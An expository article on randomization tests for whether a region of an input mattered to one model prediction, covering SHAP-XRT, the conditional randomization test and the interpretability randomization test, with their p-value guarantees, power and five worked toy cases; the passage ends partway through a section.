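# Testing whether a region of an input mattered to a single prediction

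## Background: single predictions, missing regions and randomization tests

Local interpretability is the part of machine learning research that deals with individual predictions. For example, a clinician may want to know which entries in a patient's record influenced the risk score that a trained model produced. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) gives a question of this kind: does the model's output for this patient depend on age, once blood pressure and weight are known? The trained model, which stays fixed, is the predictor $f$, and the patient's record is the input $x$. Age is the region $j$ under test. Blood pressure and weight keep their observed values during the test and form the conditioning set $C$. The record may also hold entries, such as height, that are in neither $j$ nor $C$. A region can also be a patch of pixels in a scan or a word in a sentence. Statisticians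 who work with tables call a region a "feature" or "covariate".

Most explanation methods give each input feature a score. In a clinical example from Teneggi and colleagues, the Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, are 0.30 for age, 0.15 for blood pressure, 0.35 for weight and 0.20 for height. It is unclear which of these features to report to the clinician. Reporting weight alone probably leaves out too much, while listing every feature with a positive score explains very little about how the model reached its output. Salem (2026), in *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, argues that Shapley values in general do not test whether a contribution is statistically significant. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, describe an oncologist who receives a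 treatment recommendation with a list of genes offered as its explanation. Because gene expression is highly correlated, a careless method may list genes that the model never used. The oncologist may then distrust a sound model or credit it with finding genes that drive cancer. A hypothesis test also makes such mistakes, but its user can set their rate in advance.

### Three questions about importance

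"Did age matter?" can be a question about the disease, about the model in general, or about the model's output for this patient.

The question about the disease is whether, among all patients, age carries information about who falls ill beyond what the other features carry. It concerns a population and a label, so it has an answer even if no predictor exists. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) studies the question in this form, with genetics as its main application. Conditioning on the other features matters because a feature can be uninformative alone but informative given the others. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and the label is 1 when exactly one lands heads, neither coin alone helps in guessing the label, but the two together determine it, so each matters given the other.

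Whether a feature matters to a model in general is a question about the model's average behaviour over a dataset. The usual tool for answering it is permutation importance. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on feature importance software for R, describes this as the difference in performance between the model's original predictions and those it makes when the feature is replaced with an uninformative substitute. This gives one number per feature for the whole dataset.

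For the single patient that number can mislead. Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, analysed a dataset on bicycle rentals and found that the importance of temperature and humidity for the model's predictions changed substantially over the course of a day, while the global figures were flat lines. Their local score for a feature with observed value $z$, in a case whose other features are $x_{-j}$, is

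$$\mathbb{E}_{Z' \sim P(\cdot \mid x_{-j})}\big[\ell\big(f(Z', x_{-j}),\, f(z, x_{-j})\big)\big],$$

the expected discrepancy $\ell$ between the actual output and the output with a plausible substitute $Z'$. Averaging this score over the population gives a standard global measure, conditional permutation importance, and the averaging cannot be undone. A score of 0.1 for every patient and a score of 1 for a tenth of them with 0 for the rest both come to 0.1. Wang and colleagues also list the ways in which the local score can be zero: the model does not use the feature for this case, the other features already determine its value, or all of its plausible values lead to the same output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, mark the same divide with the words "local", for explanations of single predictions such as one patient's diagnosis, and "global", for a model's behaviour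 across a dataset.

A model can also use a feature that adds no information about the disease beyond what the other features provide. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) give an example with two identical features, $X_1 = X_2$, a label equal to both, and the predictor $f(x) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$. The predictor uses $X_1$, although $X_1$ adds no information about the label once $X_2$ is known. They treat causal importance as a third, separate notion. Analyzing $f$ alone cannot show whether a change in weight would change the patient's health, because that depends on the effect of intervening on the patient.

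### Why a region cannot simply be left out

The natural way to find out whether age mattered is to remove it and see how the prediction changes. Covert and colleagues count 26 published explanation methods that work by simulating this removal. They have to simulate it because most predictors accept only complete inputs. A convolutional network trained on images of a certain size has no output for an image with a hole in it, so $f(x_C)$, as Teneggi and colleagues write it, is not defined. They exempt some architectures, including transformers, the family behind current language models. For other predictors, some methods fill the missing region with a neutral value, and others average over random replacements. Still others train a separate model for each subset of features, but they then explain those new models instead of the one in use.

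The choice of filler matters because a predictor can give odd outputs on inputs unlike its training data. If the filler is random, the output is random too, so redrawing the same patient's age and height many times gives a spread of risk scores. Any claim about whether age mattered must then be a claim about such spreads.

### The statistical vocabulary

A *conditional distribution* describes how one quantity varies among cases that have the same values of some other quantities. For example, the conditional distribution of weight given a height of 190 cm describes how weight varies among adults of that height. It is narrower than the distribution for all adults and centered on a higher weight.

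Two random quantities are *equal in distribution*, written $\overset{d}{=}$, when they take every value with the same probability. For example, the numbers on the top and bottom faces of a fair die are equal in distribution, although they differ on every throw.

A *null hypothesis* is a claim that an effect is absent, such as "this coin is fair", stated precisely enough for data to count against it. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A fair coin tossed ten times lands heads at least nine times with probability 11/1024, so nine heads give a p-value of about 0.011 in a test for too many heads. A common rule is to reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most some level $\alpha$, often 0.05.

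Rejecting a true null hypothesis, such as declaring a fair coin biased after a lucky run of heads, is a *Type I error*. A p-value is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis holds, $P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha$ for every $\alpha$. Rejecting when $p \le \alpha$ then produces a Type I error with probability at most $\alpha$. *Power* is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis. With ten tosses and $\alpha = 0.05$, only nine or ten heads lead to rejection. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time produces that many in about 38% of experiments, so the test has power of about 0.38 against it and will usually miss the bias.

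Random quantities are *exchangeable* if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For example, five cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely. They are not independent, since no card can come up twice. If $K+1$ numbers are exchangeable and no two are equal, each has probability $1/(K+1)$ of being the largest. Randomization tests use this fact to compute p-values.

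### The conditional randomization test

Candès and colleagues proposed the conditional randomization test (CRT) for the question about the disease. Its null hypothesis is that the label $Y$ is independent of feature $X_j$ given all the other features, $Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$. This means that once the other features are known, the value of $X_j$ does not change the distribution of the label. Suppose a table lists the age, blood pressure, weight, height and diagnosis of 1,000 patients. The diagnosis is the label, and age is the feature being tested.

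1. Choose a statistic $T$ that tends to be large when age matters, and compute it on the real table. Candès and colleagues use the size of age's coefficient in a lasso regression, a linear fit that pushes weak coefficients to zero.
2. For each patient, draw a new age from the conditional distribution of age given that patient's other features. The draw must not make use of the diagnosis. All other columns, and the diagnoses, stay as they are.
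3. Compute the same statistic on the altered table.
4. Repeat the redrawing $K$ times, which gives $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(K)}$, and rank the real value among them:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : T^{(k)} \ge T\}}{K+1}.$$

With 99 redrawn tables, of which two reach the real value of $T$, the p-value is 3/100.

The proof takes one line. Write $X_j^*$ for a redrawn age. Then

$$X_j^* \mid (X_{-j}, Y) \;\overset{d}{=}\; X_j \mid X_{-j} \;\overset{d}{=}\; X_j \mid (X_{-j}, Y).$$

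The left equality holds by construction, because the draw did not use the diagnosis. The right equality is the null hypothesis. If age adds nothing, the real ages are one more draw from the distribution that produced the fake ones. The $K+1$ statistics are then exchangeable, so the real one is among the top $m$ with probability at most $m/(K+1)$. The 1 in the numerator counts the real table as a member of its own comparison group; otherwise the p-value could be zero after a few draws. The smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/(K+1)$, and a test at level 0.05 needs at least 19 redraws.

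This argument holds even if the relation between the features and the label is nonlinear, noisy or wholly unknown. A poor choice of $T$ reduces power but leaves the p-value valid. However, the analyst must know the distribution of the features well enough to sample from it. Candès and colleagues present this as shifting the burden of knowledge, since classical regression makes strong assumptions about the label given the features and few about the features themselves. The method best suits experiments in which researchers set the features, as in gene knockouts, and fields where unlabelled records are plentiful. If the analyst has to estimate the conditional distribution, the p-value is no longer guaranteed to be exactly valid.

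The test is also slow because each redraw requires computing $T$ again. Candès and colleagues judge it prohibitively slow for hundreds of thousands of features if every computation is a lasso fit. *The Holdout Randomization Test for Feature Selection in Black Box Models* (2018) reduces the computation by fitting a model once and then only evaluating it on held-out data. Salem combines the CRT with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables that needs no retraining. A neural network can therefore be used in such a test, but only to measure how well the features predict the label, so the p-value is still about the disease rather than the network.

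### Why the model's output cannot replace the label

Burns and colleagues explain why the CRT is uninformative when the predictor's output $f(X)$ replaces the diagnosis. Two patients with identical records may have different diagnoses, so a diagnosis keeps some randomness after every feature is fixed, and whether it depends on age is a substantive question. The features fully determine $f(X)$, however. Once all features except age are fixed, $f(X)$ is a function of age alone, and it can be independent of age only if that function is constant over all the ages that are plausible for such a patient. In a dense neural network, every input feeds into the computation. If moving age from 61 to 62 shifts the risk score from 0.83120 to 0.83121, that is enough to make the null hypothesis false. The null is known to be false for every feature before anyone collects data, so a rejection carries no information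 and a sufficiently powerful test would select the entire record.

Raskutti and colleagues prove a formal counterpart. If the response is a deterministic and sufficiently smooth function of the features, and the tested feature can still vary over a continuous range when the others are fixed, then conditional independence holds exactly when the function does not depend on that feature. Without the second condition, the null hypothesis can be true even when the function uses the feature. In their example with two identical features, fixing $X_2$ also fixes $X_1$, so the null hypothesis is true even though $f$ uses both. This exception is little help in practice, because a trace of measurement noise in one of the two copies makes the null hypothesis false again.

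The obstacle is determinism combined with fixing everything else. If the clinician fixes only blood pressure and weight, height remains free, and the output is random whether or not age is fixed too. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) considers whether two functions of the same random quantity can be independent. They can. For example, if a number from 00 to 99 is picked at random, its two digits are independent.

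Even a workable version of the swapped test would describe how the predictor behaves over a population, whereas the clinician asked about one patient. Fixing both defects requires a different null hypothesis, about a single input $x$, with the randomness coming from redrawn regions. Under this hypothesis, the output has the same distribution whether or not region $j$ is held at its observed value.

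## The definition of local importance, and five small cases that test it

Teneggi and colleagues build this hypothesis from the completed input,

$$\widetilde X_C = [x_C,\, X_{-C}], \qquad X_{-C} \sim P(X_{-C} \mid X_C = x_C),$$

where $x_C$ denotes the observed values of the regions in $C$, and $X_{-C}$ denotes all the other regions, drawn together from their conditional distribution given $x_C$. For the patient, with blood pressure and weight in $C$, a completed input keeps those two values and adds an age and a height that could plausibly belong to someone with that blood pressure and weight. The predictor gives one output for each completed input, and repeated draws give the output distribution, which is the distribution of $f(\widetilde X_C)$. The null hypothesis of local unimportance is

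$$H_{0,j,C}:\quad f(\widetilde X_{C\cup\{j\}}) \overset{d}{=} f(\widetilde X_C).$$

Region $j$ is important for the input $x$, given $C$, when this equality fails. If $j$ is age, only height varies on the left, while both age and height vary on the right. The heights on the two sides also come from different distributions, because those on the left are drawn given the patient's age. Teneggi and colleagues state the null for a predictor with outputs between 0 and 1, but it makes sense for any output.

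Since all the draws are conditional, we can also read the null as a claim about groups of patients. The right side is the distribution of risk scores among all patients who share this patient's blood pressure and weight. The left side is the distribution among those who also share this patient's age. Age is unimportant if narrowing the group doesn't change the distribution of scores.

The right side is therefore an average of left sides over the ages of such patients. Suppose that young, middle-aged and old patients are equally common, and that the model labels 20%, 50% and 80% of them as high risk. The average over the whole group is 50%, so the null is true for a middle-aged patient and false for a young or old one. Full conditional independence between the output and age is a stronger claim than the local null, because it requires the same percentage in all three age bands, while the local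 null concerns only this patient's age.

### One verdict for each input, region and conditioning set

A region $j$ is judged important for a specific input $x$ and a specific conditioning set $C$. For a patient with four features, each feature has $2^3 = 8$ possible conditioning sets, so there are $4 \times 8 = 32$ null hypotheses for that patient. With 16 regions, each region has $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible conditioning sets.

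At one extreme, $C$ is empty. The right side is then the distribution of the model's outputs over the whole population, and the question is whether knowing region $j$ alone changes it.

At the other extreme, $C$ contains every region except $j$. Adding $j$ leaves nothing to redraw, so $f(\widetilde X_{C\cup\{j\}})$ is the single number $f(x)$. The null is then true only if practically every plausible value of region $j$ gives exactly the output $f(x)$. The local score of Wang and colleagues is zero under the same condition. A dense neural network will rarely meet it, so the problem with determinism occurs here too. A tiny influence can also make the null false for smaller sets $C$, but the output then varies on both sides of the comparison, so a tiny difference is hard to detect.

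Measures of importance over a whole population can also depend on a chosen conditioning set. *xplainfi* describes one such measure, relative feature importance, which replaces a feature with draws that depend only on the features in a set $G$. If $G$ is empty, this gives ordinary permutation importance, and if $G$ contains all other features, it gives the conditional version. This procedure redraws only the feature of interest, whereas completing the input redraws everything outside $C$.

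### The earlier null hypothesis of Burns and colleagues

Burns and colleagues always keep every region outside the tested one at its observed value. Their null hypothesis is that a statistic $T$ of the output, such as the output itself, is stochastically less on the real input than on inputs with the tested region redrawn. A random quantity $Y$ is *stochastically less* than $Z$ if $P(Y > u) \le P(Z > u)$ for every number $u$. The analyst tests the boundary case, where the two distributions are equal, because it is the only case under the null that one can sample from. This case gives large values of $T$ at least as much probability as any other case does, so its p-value is conservative for the others.

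One difference from the later definition is direction. Suppose a patient's low weight lowers the risk score. The equality fails, so weight is important in the sense of Teneggi and colleagues. With $T$ equal to the output, the inequality holds, so weight is unimportant in the sense of Burns and colleagues. (The p-value that Teneggi and colleagues propose also looks only for increases. They test for decreases by replacing $f$ with $1-f$.)

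The other difference is what each method treats as random. Burns and colleagues treat the real output as one draw from a distribution and call a region important if that output is surprising next to the redrawn ones. For Teneggi and colleagues, $f(x)$ is a fixed number once $C$ contains all the other regions. The two computations are then the same, as Teneggi and colleagues point out, but the same p-value is used to test two different claims. Case 4 below gives an input for which one claim is true and the other false.

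### Case 1: two lesions where one would do

A predictor outputs 1 for a scan if at least one of two regions holds a lesion, and 0 otherwise. Each region holds a lesion with probability 0.3, independently of the other. The scan $x$ has lesions in both regions.

With $C$ empty, a redrawn scan has at least one lesion with probability $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. Fixing region 1, lesion included, raises the chance of output 1 from 0.51 to 1, so region 1 is important. With region 2 in $C$, the output is 1 whether or not region 1 is also fixed, so region 1 is unimportant. By symmetry, the same holds for region 2. An analyst who always fixes everything else would find no important region in a scan that the model labels positive because of two lesions. Treating the pair as one region avoids this, since fixing both raises the chance from 0.51 to 1.

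The next table shows whether region 1 is locally important in each of the four possible scans. Each entry gives the chance of output 1 before and after fixing region 1.

| Lesions in the scan | $C$ empty | $C$ = {region 2} |
|---|---|---|
| Both regions | 0.51 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Region 1 only | 0.51 → 1 | 0.30 → 1 |
| Region 2 only | 0.51 → 0.30 | 1 → 1 |
| Neither | 0.51 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0 |

Given region 2, region 1 is important exactly when region 2 is clear. A region without a lesion can be important because knowing that it is clear makes a positive output less likely. If there are no lesions, region 1 is important for both choices of $C$, so the redundancy exists only for positive scans.

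Teneggi and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of human blood smears. They trained a network to label an image positive if it contained at least one trophozoite, an infectious type of cell, and it reached more than 99% accuracy on validation images. They then divided images into quadrants and tested each quadrant with all eight conditioning sets $C$. In an image with one infected cell, the quadrant containing that cell was important given every $C$. In an image with infected cells in two quadrants, the test for one of these quadrants rejected the null only when $C$ left out the other, which was the case for four of the eight sets.

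They also cut an image with six infected cells into 16 regions. The rejections for a region with an infected cell came mostly from sets $C$ of uninfected regions, and there were no rejections for an uninfected region. In both experiments, however, they filled missing regions with the average training image instead of a random draw, so each side of the comparison was a single number. The results therefore illustrate redundancy but do not test the conditional draws in the definition.

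### Case 2: a region the model never reads

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be standard normal with correlation 0.8, and let $f(x) = x_2$, so the predictor does not use region 1. The input has $x_1 = 2$.

With nothing fixed, the output is a draw of $X_2$, so it follows $N(0, 1)$. Once $x_1 = 2$ is fixed, region 2 is drawn from its conditional distribution, which has mean $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ and variance $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The output then follows $N(1.6, 0.36)$ instead of $N(0, 1)$, so region 1 is important given the empty set. It would be important even if $x_1 = 0$, because the variance would still fall from 1 to 0.36. Given region 2, the output is $x_2$ whether or not region 1 is fixed, so region 1 is unimportant.

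The verdict for the empty set is right that someone who knows only $x_1 = 2$ should expect a higher output than someone who knows nothing, but it is wrong about whether the model used region 1. Similarly, knowing that someone is 190 cm tall helps predict the output of a model that reads only weight.

Tests with small conditioning sets could mislead an oncologist who wants to know which genes a model used, because a gene that the model does not use will be important whenever $C$ omits a correlated gene that it does use. Larger sets can prevent this. If $C$ contains every region that $f$ uses, the output is fixed, and no other region can change it. If $C$ contains all regions except the one being tested, the null can be false only if the model uses that region. Drawing region 2 from its marginal distribution would also make region 1 unimportant here, but it could pair values that never occur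 together. The section on replacement distributions discusses this choice.

### Case 3: exact duplicates

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal, as when a table lists the same weight in two columns, and $f$ uses only $X_1$. Fixing region 2 then also fixes region 1, as in the example of Raskutti and colleagues. Region 1 is therefore unimportant given region 2, although it is the only region the model uses.

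With $C$ empty, fixing region 1 determines the output, so region 1 is important unless $f$ gives practically the same output for everyone. Fixing region 2 determines $X_1$ and therefore also the output, so under the definition either both regions are important or neither is. No method that feeds the model only plausible inputs could distinguish the regions, because a model that reads only the second column would give the same output as $f$ on every input that occurs. Telling the two models apart requires an input with different weights in the two columns.

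A little noise again changes the result. Let $f(x) = x_1$, and let the two regions be standard normal with correlation 0.99 instead of 1. Given $x_2$, region 1 still varies, with variance $1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199$ and a standard deviation of about 0.14. Fixing region 1 removes this spread, so region 1 is now important given region 2, while region 2 remains unimportant given region 1. The definition now identifies the region that the model uses, but the difference is small, and a test with few draws may miss it.

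Wang and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem for temperature and season, which predict each other well. Fixing the temperature leaves few plausible seasons, and fixing the season leaves a narrow range of temperatures, so each can get a low score even if the model relies on both. Wang and colleagues advise against concluding that the two are jointly unimportant, and they also score them as a group. The group score need not equal the sum of the two single scores, because temperature and season vary together when the analyst redraws them jointly. Case 1 also needed a joint test, but there the regions were independent and the redundancy came from the predictor.

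### Case 4: equal means

The predictor is $f(x) = x_1$ with $X_1$ standard normal, and the patient has $x_1 = 0$. Any other regions are independent of region 1. The output follows $N(0,1)$ when nothing is fixed and is exactly 0 when region 1 is fixed. The mean is 0 in both cases, so the marginal contribution of region 1 is zero. But fixing region 1 removes the spread, so the distributions differ and the null is false.

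The local score of Wang and colleagues helps to separate the two kinds of change. If the squared difference measures the discrepancy between outputs, the score for a feature with observed value $z$ is the sum

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}[f(Z', x_{-j})]}_{\text{dispersion}} + \underbrace{\big(f(z, x_{-j}) - \mathbb{E}[f(Z', x_{-j})]\big)^2}_{\text{displacement}},$$

where $Z'$ is a plausible substitute for $z$. Dispersion is large when plausible substitutes give very different outputs. Displacement is large when the actual output lies far from their average. For the patient with $x_1 = 0$, dispersion is 1 and displacement is 0. For a patient with $x_1 = 2$, dispersion is still 1 and displacement is 4. Averaged over all patients, both terms equal 1, and Wang and colleagues prove that the two terms always have equal averages under squared loss. For a single patient they can be far apart.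 A measure that compares the output with the best prediction from the other features keeps only displacement, so it would give region 1 a score of zero for the first patient.

Burns and colleagues would also reach a different conclusion for this patient. An output of 0 is not surprising, because it lies in the middle of $N(0,1)$ and about half of the redrawn outputs exceed it. They made this reading explicit in a simulation, where they trained a network to output the sum of the absolute values of 25 features. In one version the features were independent, and each value came from $N(4,1)$ with probability 0.3 and otherwise from $N(0,1)$, which was also the replacement distribution. The network used every feature, but they counted a feature as important only if its value had come from $N(4,1)$.

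The better reading depends on the question. A clinician who asks why a patient's score is unusually high wants the features with unusual values, so an average age is not part of the answer. An auditor who asks whether the score depended on age at all needs the equality, because an average age still fixed the score at an average value when the score could have been high or low.

### Case 5: a feature that works only through another

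In a simulation by Teneggi and Sulam, the features are $Z_1 \sim N(1,1)$, $Z_2 \sim N(-1,1)$ and $Z_3$, which is normal with mean $Z_1$ and variance 1. The predictor is

$$f(z) = S(w_1 z_1 + w_3 z_3 + w_{23}\, z_2 z_3),$$

where the $w$s are fixed coefficients and $S$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The feature under test is $z_2$, which enters only through its product with $z_3$, and $C$ contains $z_3$ alone.

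If $z_3 = 0$, the product is zero whatever value $z_2$ has, so the output is $S(w_1 Z_1)$, where $Z_1$ given $z_3 = 0$ is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. Fixing $z_2$ does not change this distribution, because $Z_2$ is independent of the other two features. The two output distributions are therefore identical, so $z_2$ is unimportant given $z_3$.

Now let $z_3 = 0.5$ and $z_2 = 1$. The product contributes $0.5\,w_{23}$ to the argument of the sigmoid when $z_2$ is fixed, and $-0.5\,w_{23}$ on average when $z_2$ is redrawn, since $Z_2$ has mean $-1$. The null is therefore false unless $w_{23} = 0$. Teneggi and Sulam plotted the output distributions with $z_2$ fixed at $1$ and with it redrawn. The two overlapped at $z_3 = 0$, but at $z_3 = 0.5$ the distribution with $z_2$ fixed lay slightly to the right.

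Even for the patient with $z_3 = 0$, $z_2$ is unimportant only when $z_3$ is in $C$. Suppose $w_{23} = 1$ and the other coefficients are zero. With $C$ empty, $Z_3$ varies around a mean of 1, and fixing $z_2 = 1$ moves the average argument of the sigmoid from $-1$ to 1. So $z_2$ is important given nothing and unimportant given $z_3$. The same was true of region 1 in the first two cases, but for two other reasons. Here, $z_2$ has no effect once $z_3$ is fixed at its observed value of 0.

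Burns and colleagues used a similar switch in another of their simulations. Their predictor adds a weight for each pair of features in which both have an absolute value of at least 3. If a feature's partner has an absolute value below 3, changing the feature alone cannot affect the output, so the feature is unimportant however extreme its own value.

Teneggi and Sulam also tested an interaction, using a trained network that counted coloured handwritten digits in artificial images. An extra red three appeared in an image with probability 0.9 if the number of orange threes times the number of green fives was at least 3, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Without orange threes, the number of green fives therefore makes no difference to the number of red threes. With one orange three, the probability of an extra red three is about 0.37 on average, and it rises to 0.9 when there are known to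 be three green fives. They tested whether the observed number of green fives mattered for the predicted number of red threes, given the number of orange threes. The test rejected the null hypothesis in nearly every repetition on images with orange threes, and kept false rejections at the chosen 5% level on images without them.

Teneggi and Sulam compare this with a heat map of influential pixels for the same predictions. The map highlighted only the red threes, and they regard the missing green fives as a weakness of such maps. Case 2 suggests that the green fives may instead matter only because images with many of them tend to contain more red threes. A network doesn't need green fives to count red threes well, so the heat map may correctly leave them out while the test correctly detects that they carry information about the network's output.

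### Which senses of "important" the definition captures

In all five cases, region $j$ is important given $C$ if someone who already knows the regions in $C$ would change their expectations about the output after learning region $j$. This is a precise notion of information about the output, but it only partly matches what people usually mean by "important".

When people say a region matters, they may mean that it is enough to produce the prediction or that the prediction needs it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both senses through average outputs. A set of features is sufficient if fixing it brings the average output close to $f(x)$. It is necessary if averaging over it, with everything else fixed, brings the output close to the baseline, which is the average with nothing fixed. In the scan with two lesions, each region is sufficient because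 fixing it gives an output of 1. Neither is necessary, because the other lesion keeps the output at 1 instead of the baseline of 0.51. The two regions together are both sufficient and necessary. The null with $C$ empty is thus related to sufficiency, and the null with all other regions in $C$ is related to necessity. But a null is false if the distribution changes at all, while sufficiency requires the average to be close to $f(x)$. In Case 4 the baseline already equals $f(x)$, so even the empty set is sufficient, and region 1 has nothing left to explain under a definition based on averages.

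Lawyers and philosophers often ask whether an outcome would have occurred "but for" some factor. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) relates this to the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the factor, given that the factor and the outcome were both present. Across all scans in Case 1 with a lesion in region 1, this probability is 0.7, the chance that region 2 is clear. For a scan known to have a second lesion, it is 0. A "but for" question must therefore also state what else is known about the scan.

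"Important" can also mean that the model used the region. A false null shows this only if $C$ contains all the other regions, or at least those the model uses. A true null never shows that the model ignored the region, since a duplicate in $C$ can hide a region the model relies on. The null also does not distinguish a region that supports the prediction from one that counts against it, or a large change from a small one.

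The statement "age was important" leaves out $C$, and there is no obvious way to supply it. If the statement means that age was important for at least one $C$, the unread region in Case 2 was important too. If it means that age was important for every $C$, neither lesion in Case 1 was important.

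## The randomization tests and their error guarantees

With the predictor and a way to redraw missing regions, an analyst can draw as many samples as needed from both output distributions in the null hypothesis of local unimportance. The explanation randomization test (XRT), which Teneggi and colleagues published as SHAP-XRT, compares these samples. It needs no labels or additional patients. The analyst chooses the input $x$, the region $j$, the conditioning set $C$, a statistic $T$, a sample size $L$ and a number of repetitions $K$.

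1. Draw $L$ completed inputs in which region $j$ and the regions in $C$ keep their observed values. Run the predictor on them and reduce the $L$ outputs to one number $t$ with the statistic $T$, for example their mean.
2. Draw $L$ completed inputs in which only the regions in $C$ keep their observed values, and compute the same statistic from their outputs.
3. Repeat step 2 with new draws until there are $K$ null statistics, $t^{(1)}, \dots, t^{(K)}$.
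4. Compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : t^{(k)} \ge t\}}{K+1}.$$

The test of age given blood pressure and weight redraws only the patient's height in step 1, then redraws age and height together in step 2. The predictor runs 1,000 times when $L = 10$ and $K = 99$.

The formula is the same as in the conditional randomization test (CRT). In the CRT, $t$ comes from a real table of patients, but in the XRT it usually comes from simulated draws too, so two runs of the XRT on the same patient can give different p-values.

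### Why the p-value is valid

If the null hypothesis is true, the $K+1$ sets of outputs each consist of $L$ independent draws from the same distribution, so the $K+1$ statistics are independent and identically distributed, and therefore exchangeable. Teneggi and colleagues base their proof on this.

Let $r$ be the largest whole number that does not exceed $\alpha(K+1)$. The p-value is at most $\alpha$ exactly when at most $r$ of the $K+1$ statistics, including $t$ itself, are at least as large as $t$. In any list of $K+1$ numbers, at most $r$ can have this property, because they are all at least as large as the smallest one that has it, and at most $r$ numbers in the list are that large. By exchangeability, $t$ is equally likely to be in any position in the list, so it has the property with probability at most $r/(K+1) \le \alpha$.

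This argument works for any predictor and any statistic, as long as the analyst chooses the statistic before seeing the outputs. Ties can only make the p-value larger. If the draws come from an imperfect model of the data, the p-value is still valid for testing whether the two simulated output distributions are equal, but that may not be the question of interest.

Leaving out the 1 in the numerator and in the denominator looks harmless but breaks the guarantee. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that the simple proportion $b/K$, where $b$ is the number of null statistics at least as large as $t$, leads to a false rejection with probability

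$$\frac{\lfloor K\alpha \rfloor + 1}{K+1}$$

when the statistics are continuous. With $K = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 2/21, or about 9.5% instead of 5%. The problem is worse with many tests. In their example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. An image with 16 regions has $16 \times 32{,}768 = 524{,}288$ null hypotheses, so the same mistake could produce more than 500 such zeros.

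### What L and K do

In the two-lesion scan from Case 1, with $C$ empty, a larger $L$ lowers the expected p-value. With region 1 fixed, every output is 1, so the mean $t$ is 1 for every $L$. With nothing fixed, each output is 1 with probability 0.51, so a null mean equals 1 with probability $0.51^L$. With $K = 99$, the expected p-value is therefore $(1 + 99 \times 0.51^L)/100$.

| $L$ | Chance that a null mean reaches 1 | Expected p-value | Chance of rejection at 0.05 |
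|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | almost 0 |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.044 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 0.011 | almost 100% |

The null hypothesis is false in all three rows, but with $L = 1$ the test almost never detects this. A single output of 1 is unremarkable when half of the null outputs are also 1, but ten in a row would be very unusual if nothing were fixed.

The number of repetitions $K$ determines how finely the test can measure the rank of $t$. As in the CRT, the p-value cannot be smaller than $1/(K+1)$, so rejecting at the 0.05 level requires $K \ge 19$. With $K = 19$, the test rejects only if $t$ exceeds all 19 null statistics, which happens in about 51% of runs for $L = 5$. The chance of rejection rises to 74% with $K = 99$ and to over 99% with $K = 999$.

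Increasing $K$ can't make up for an $L$ that is too small. With $L = 4$, a null mean reaches 1 with probability 0.068, so as $K$ grows, the p-value settles near 0.068 and rejection at 0.05 becomes less likely. Increasing $L$ usually raises power, but a very large $L$ also makes the test reject for tiny differences (see the section on the size of a change).

### The direction and the statistic

The p-value is small only if $t$ is large, so the XRT with the mean as its statistic detects only increases. Teneggi and colleagues therefore use $1-f$ to look for decreases. In the scan with a lesion only in region 2, again with $C$ empty, fixing region 1 makes $f$ less likely to output 1, so the test of $f$ almost never rejects. Fixing region 1 also raises the chance that the reversed predictor $1-f$ outputs 1 from 0.49 to 0.70.

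This change is smaller than in the scan with two lesions, and $L = 10$ is no longer enough. With $K = 99$, the test of $1-f$ rejects in about 26% of runs when $L = 10$ and about 99% when $L = 100$. To detect changes in both directions, an analyst can run both tests at level 0.025, which keeps the total chance of a false rejection at 0.05 or less but requires $K \ge 39$.

A test based on the mean can also fail to detect a difference. In Case 4, where fixing region 1 removes the spread but leaves the mean at 0, about half of the null means exceed 0 no matter how large $L$ is. With $K = 99$, the expected p-value is 0.505, and the test almost never rejects.

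Using minus the variance of the outputs as the statistic solves this. In every sample of two or more outputs, the variance is 0 when region 1 is fixed and positive when region 1 is redrawn. So $t = 0$, every null statistic is negative, and the p-value is always 1/100. The minus sign is needed because the test counts large values as evidence, and without it the p-value would always be 1.

The mean, the median, a quantile and the maximum are all valid test statistics, but each is sensitive to different changes. An analyst who tries several on the same draws and reports the smallest p-value needs to correct for multiple testing.

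### The interpretability randomization test

The interpretability randomization test (IRT), the earlier test by Burns and colleagues, uses the same calculation, conditioning on all regions except $j$. If the statistic is the output itself, the p-value is based on the rank of $f(x)$ among $K$ outputs with region $j$ redrawn. It is small if $f(x)$ is high compared with the outputs for other plausible values of region $j$.

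For $f(x) = x_1$ and $K = 99$, a patient with $x_1 = 2$ has an expected p-value of about 0.03, because only 2.3% of redrawn values exceed 2. A patient with $x_1 = 0$ has an expected p-value of about 0.5, although the predictor uses region 1 for both patients. Whether the second result is a failure of the test depends on what one treats as random.

In the XRT's *fixed-input reading*, only the redraws are random. If the null hypothesis is true, practically every redraw reproduces $f(x)$, all the null statistics tie with $t$ and the p-value is 1, so the test never rejects a true null. But this is an inefficient way to test such a strict null. A single redraw with a different output disproves it, yet the patient with $x_1 = 0$ still gets a p-value near 0.5.

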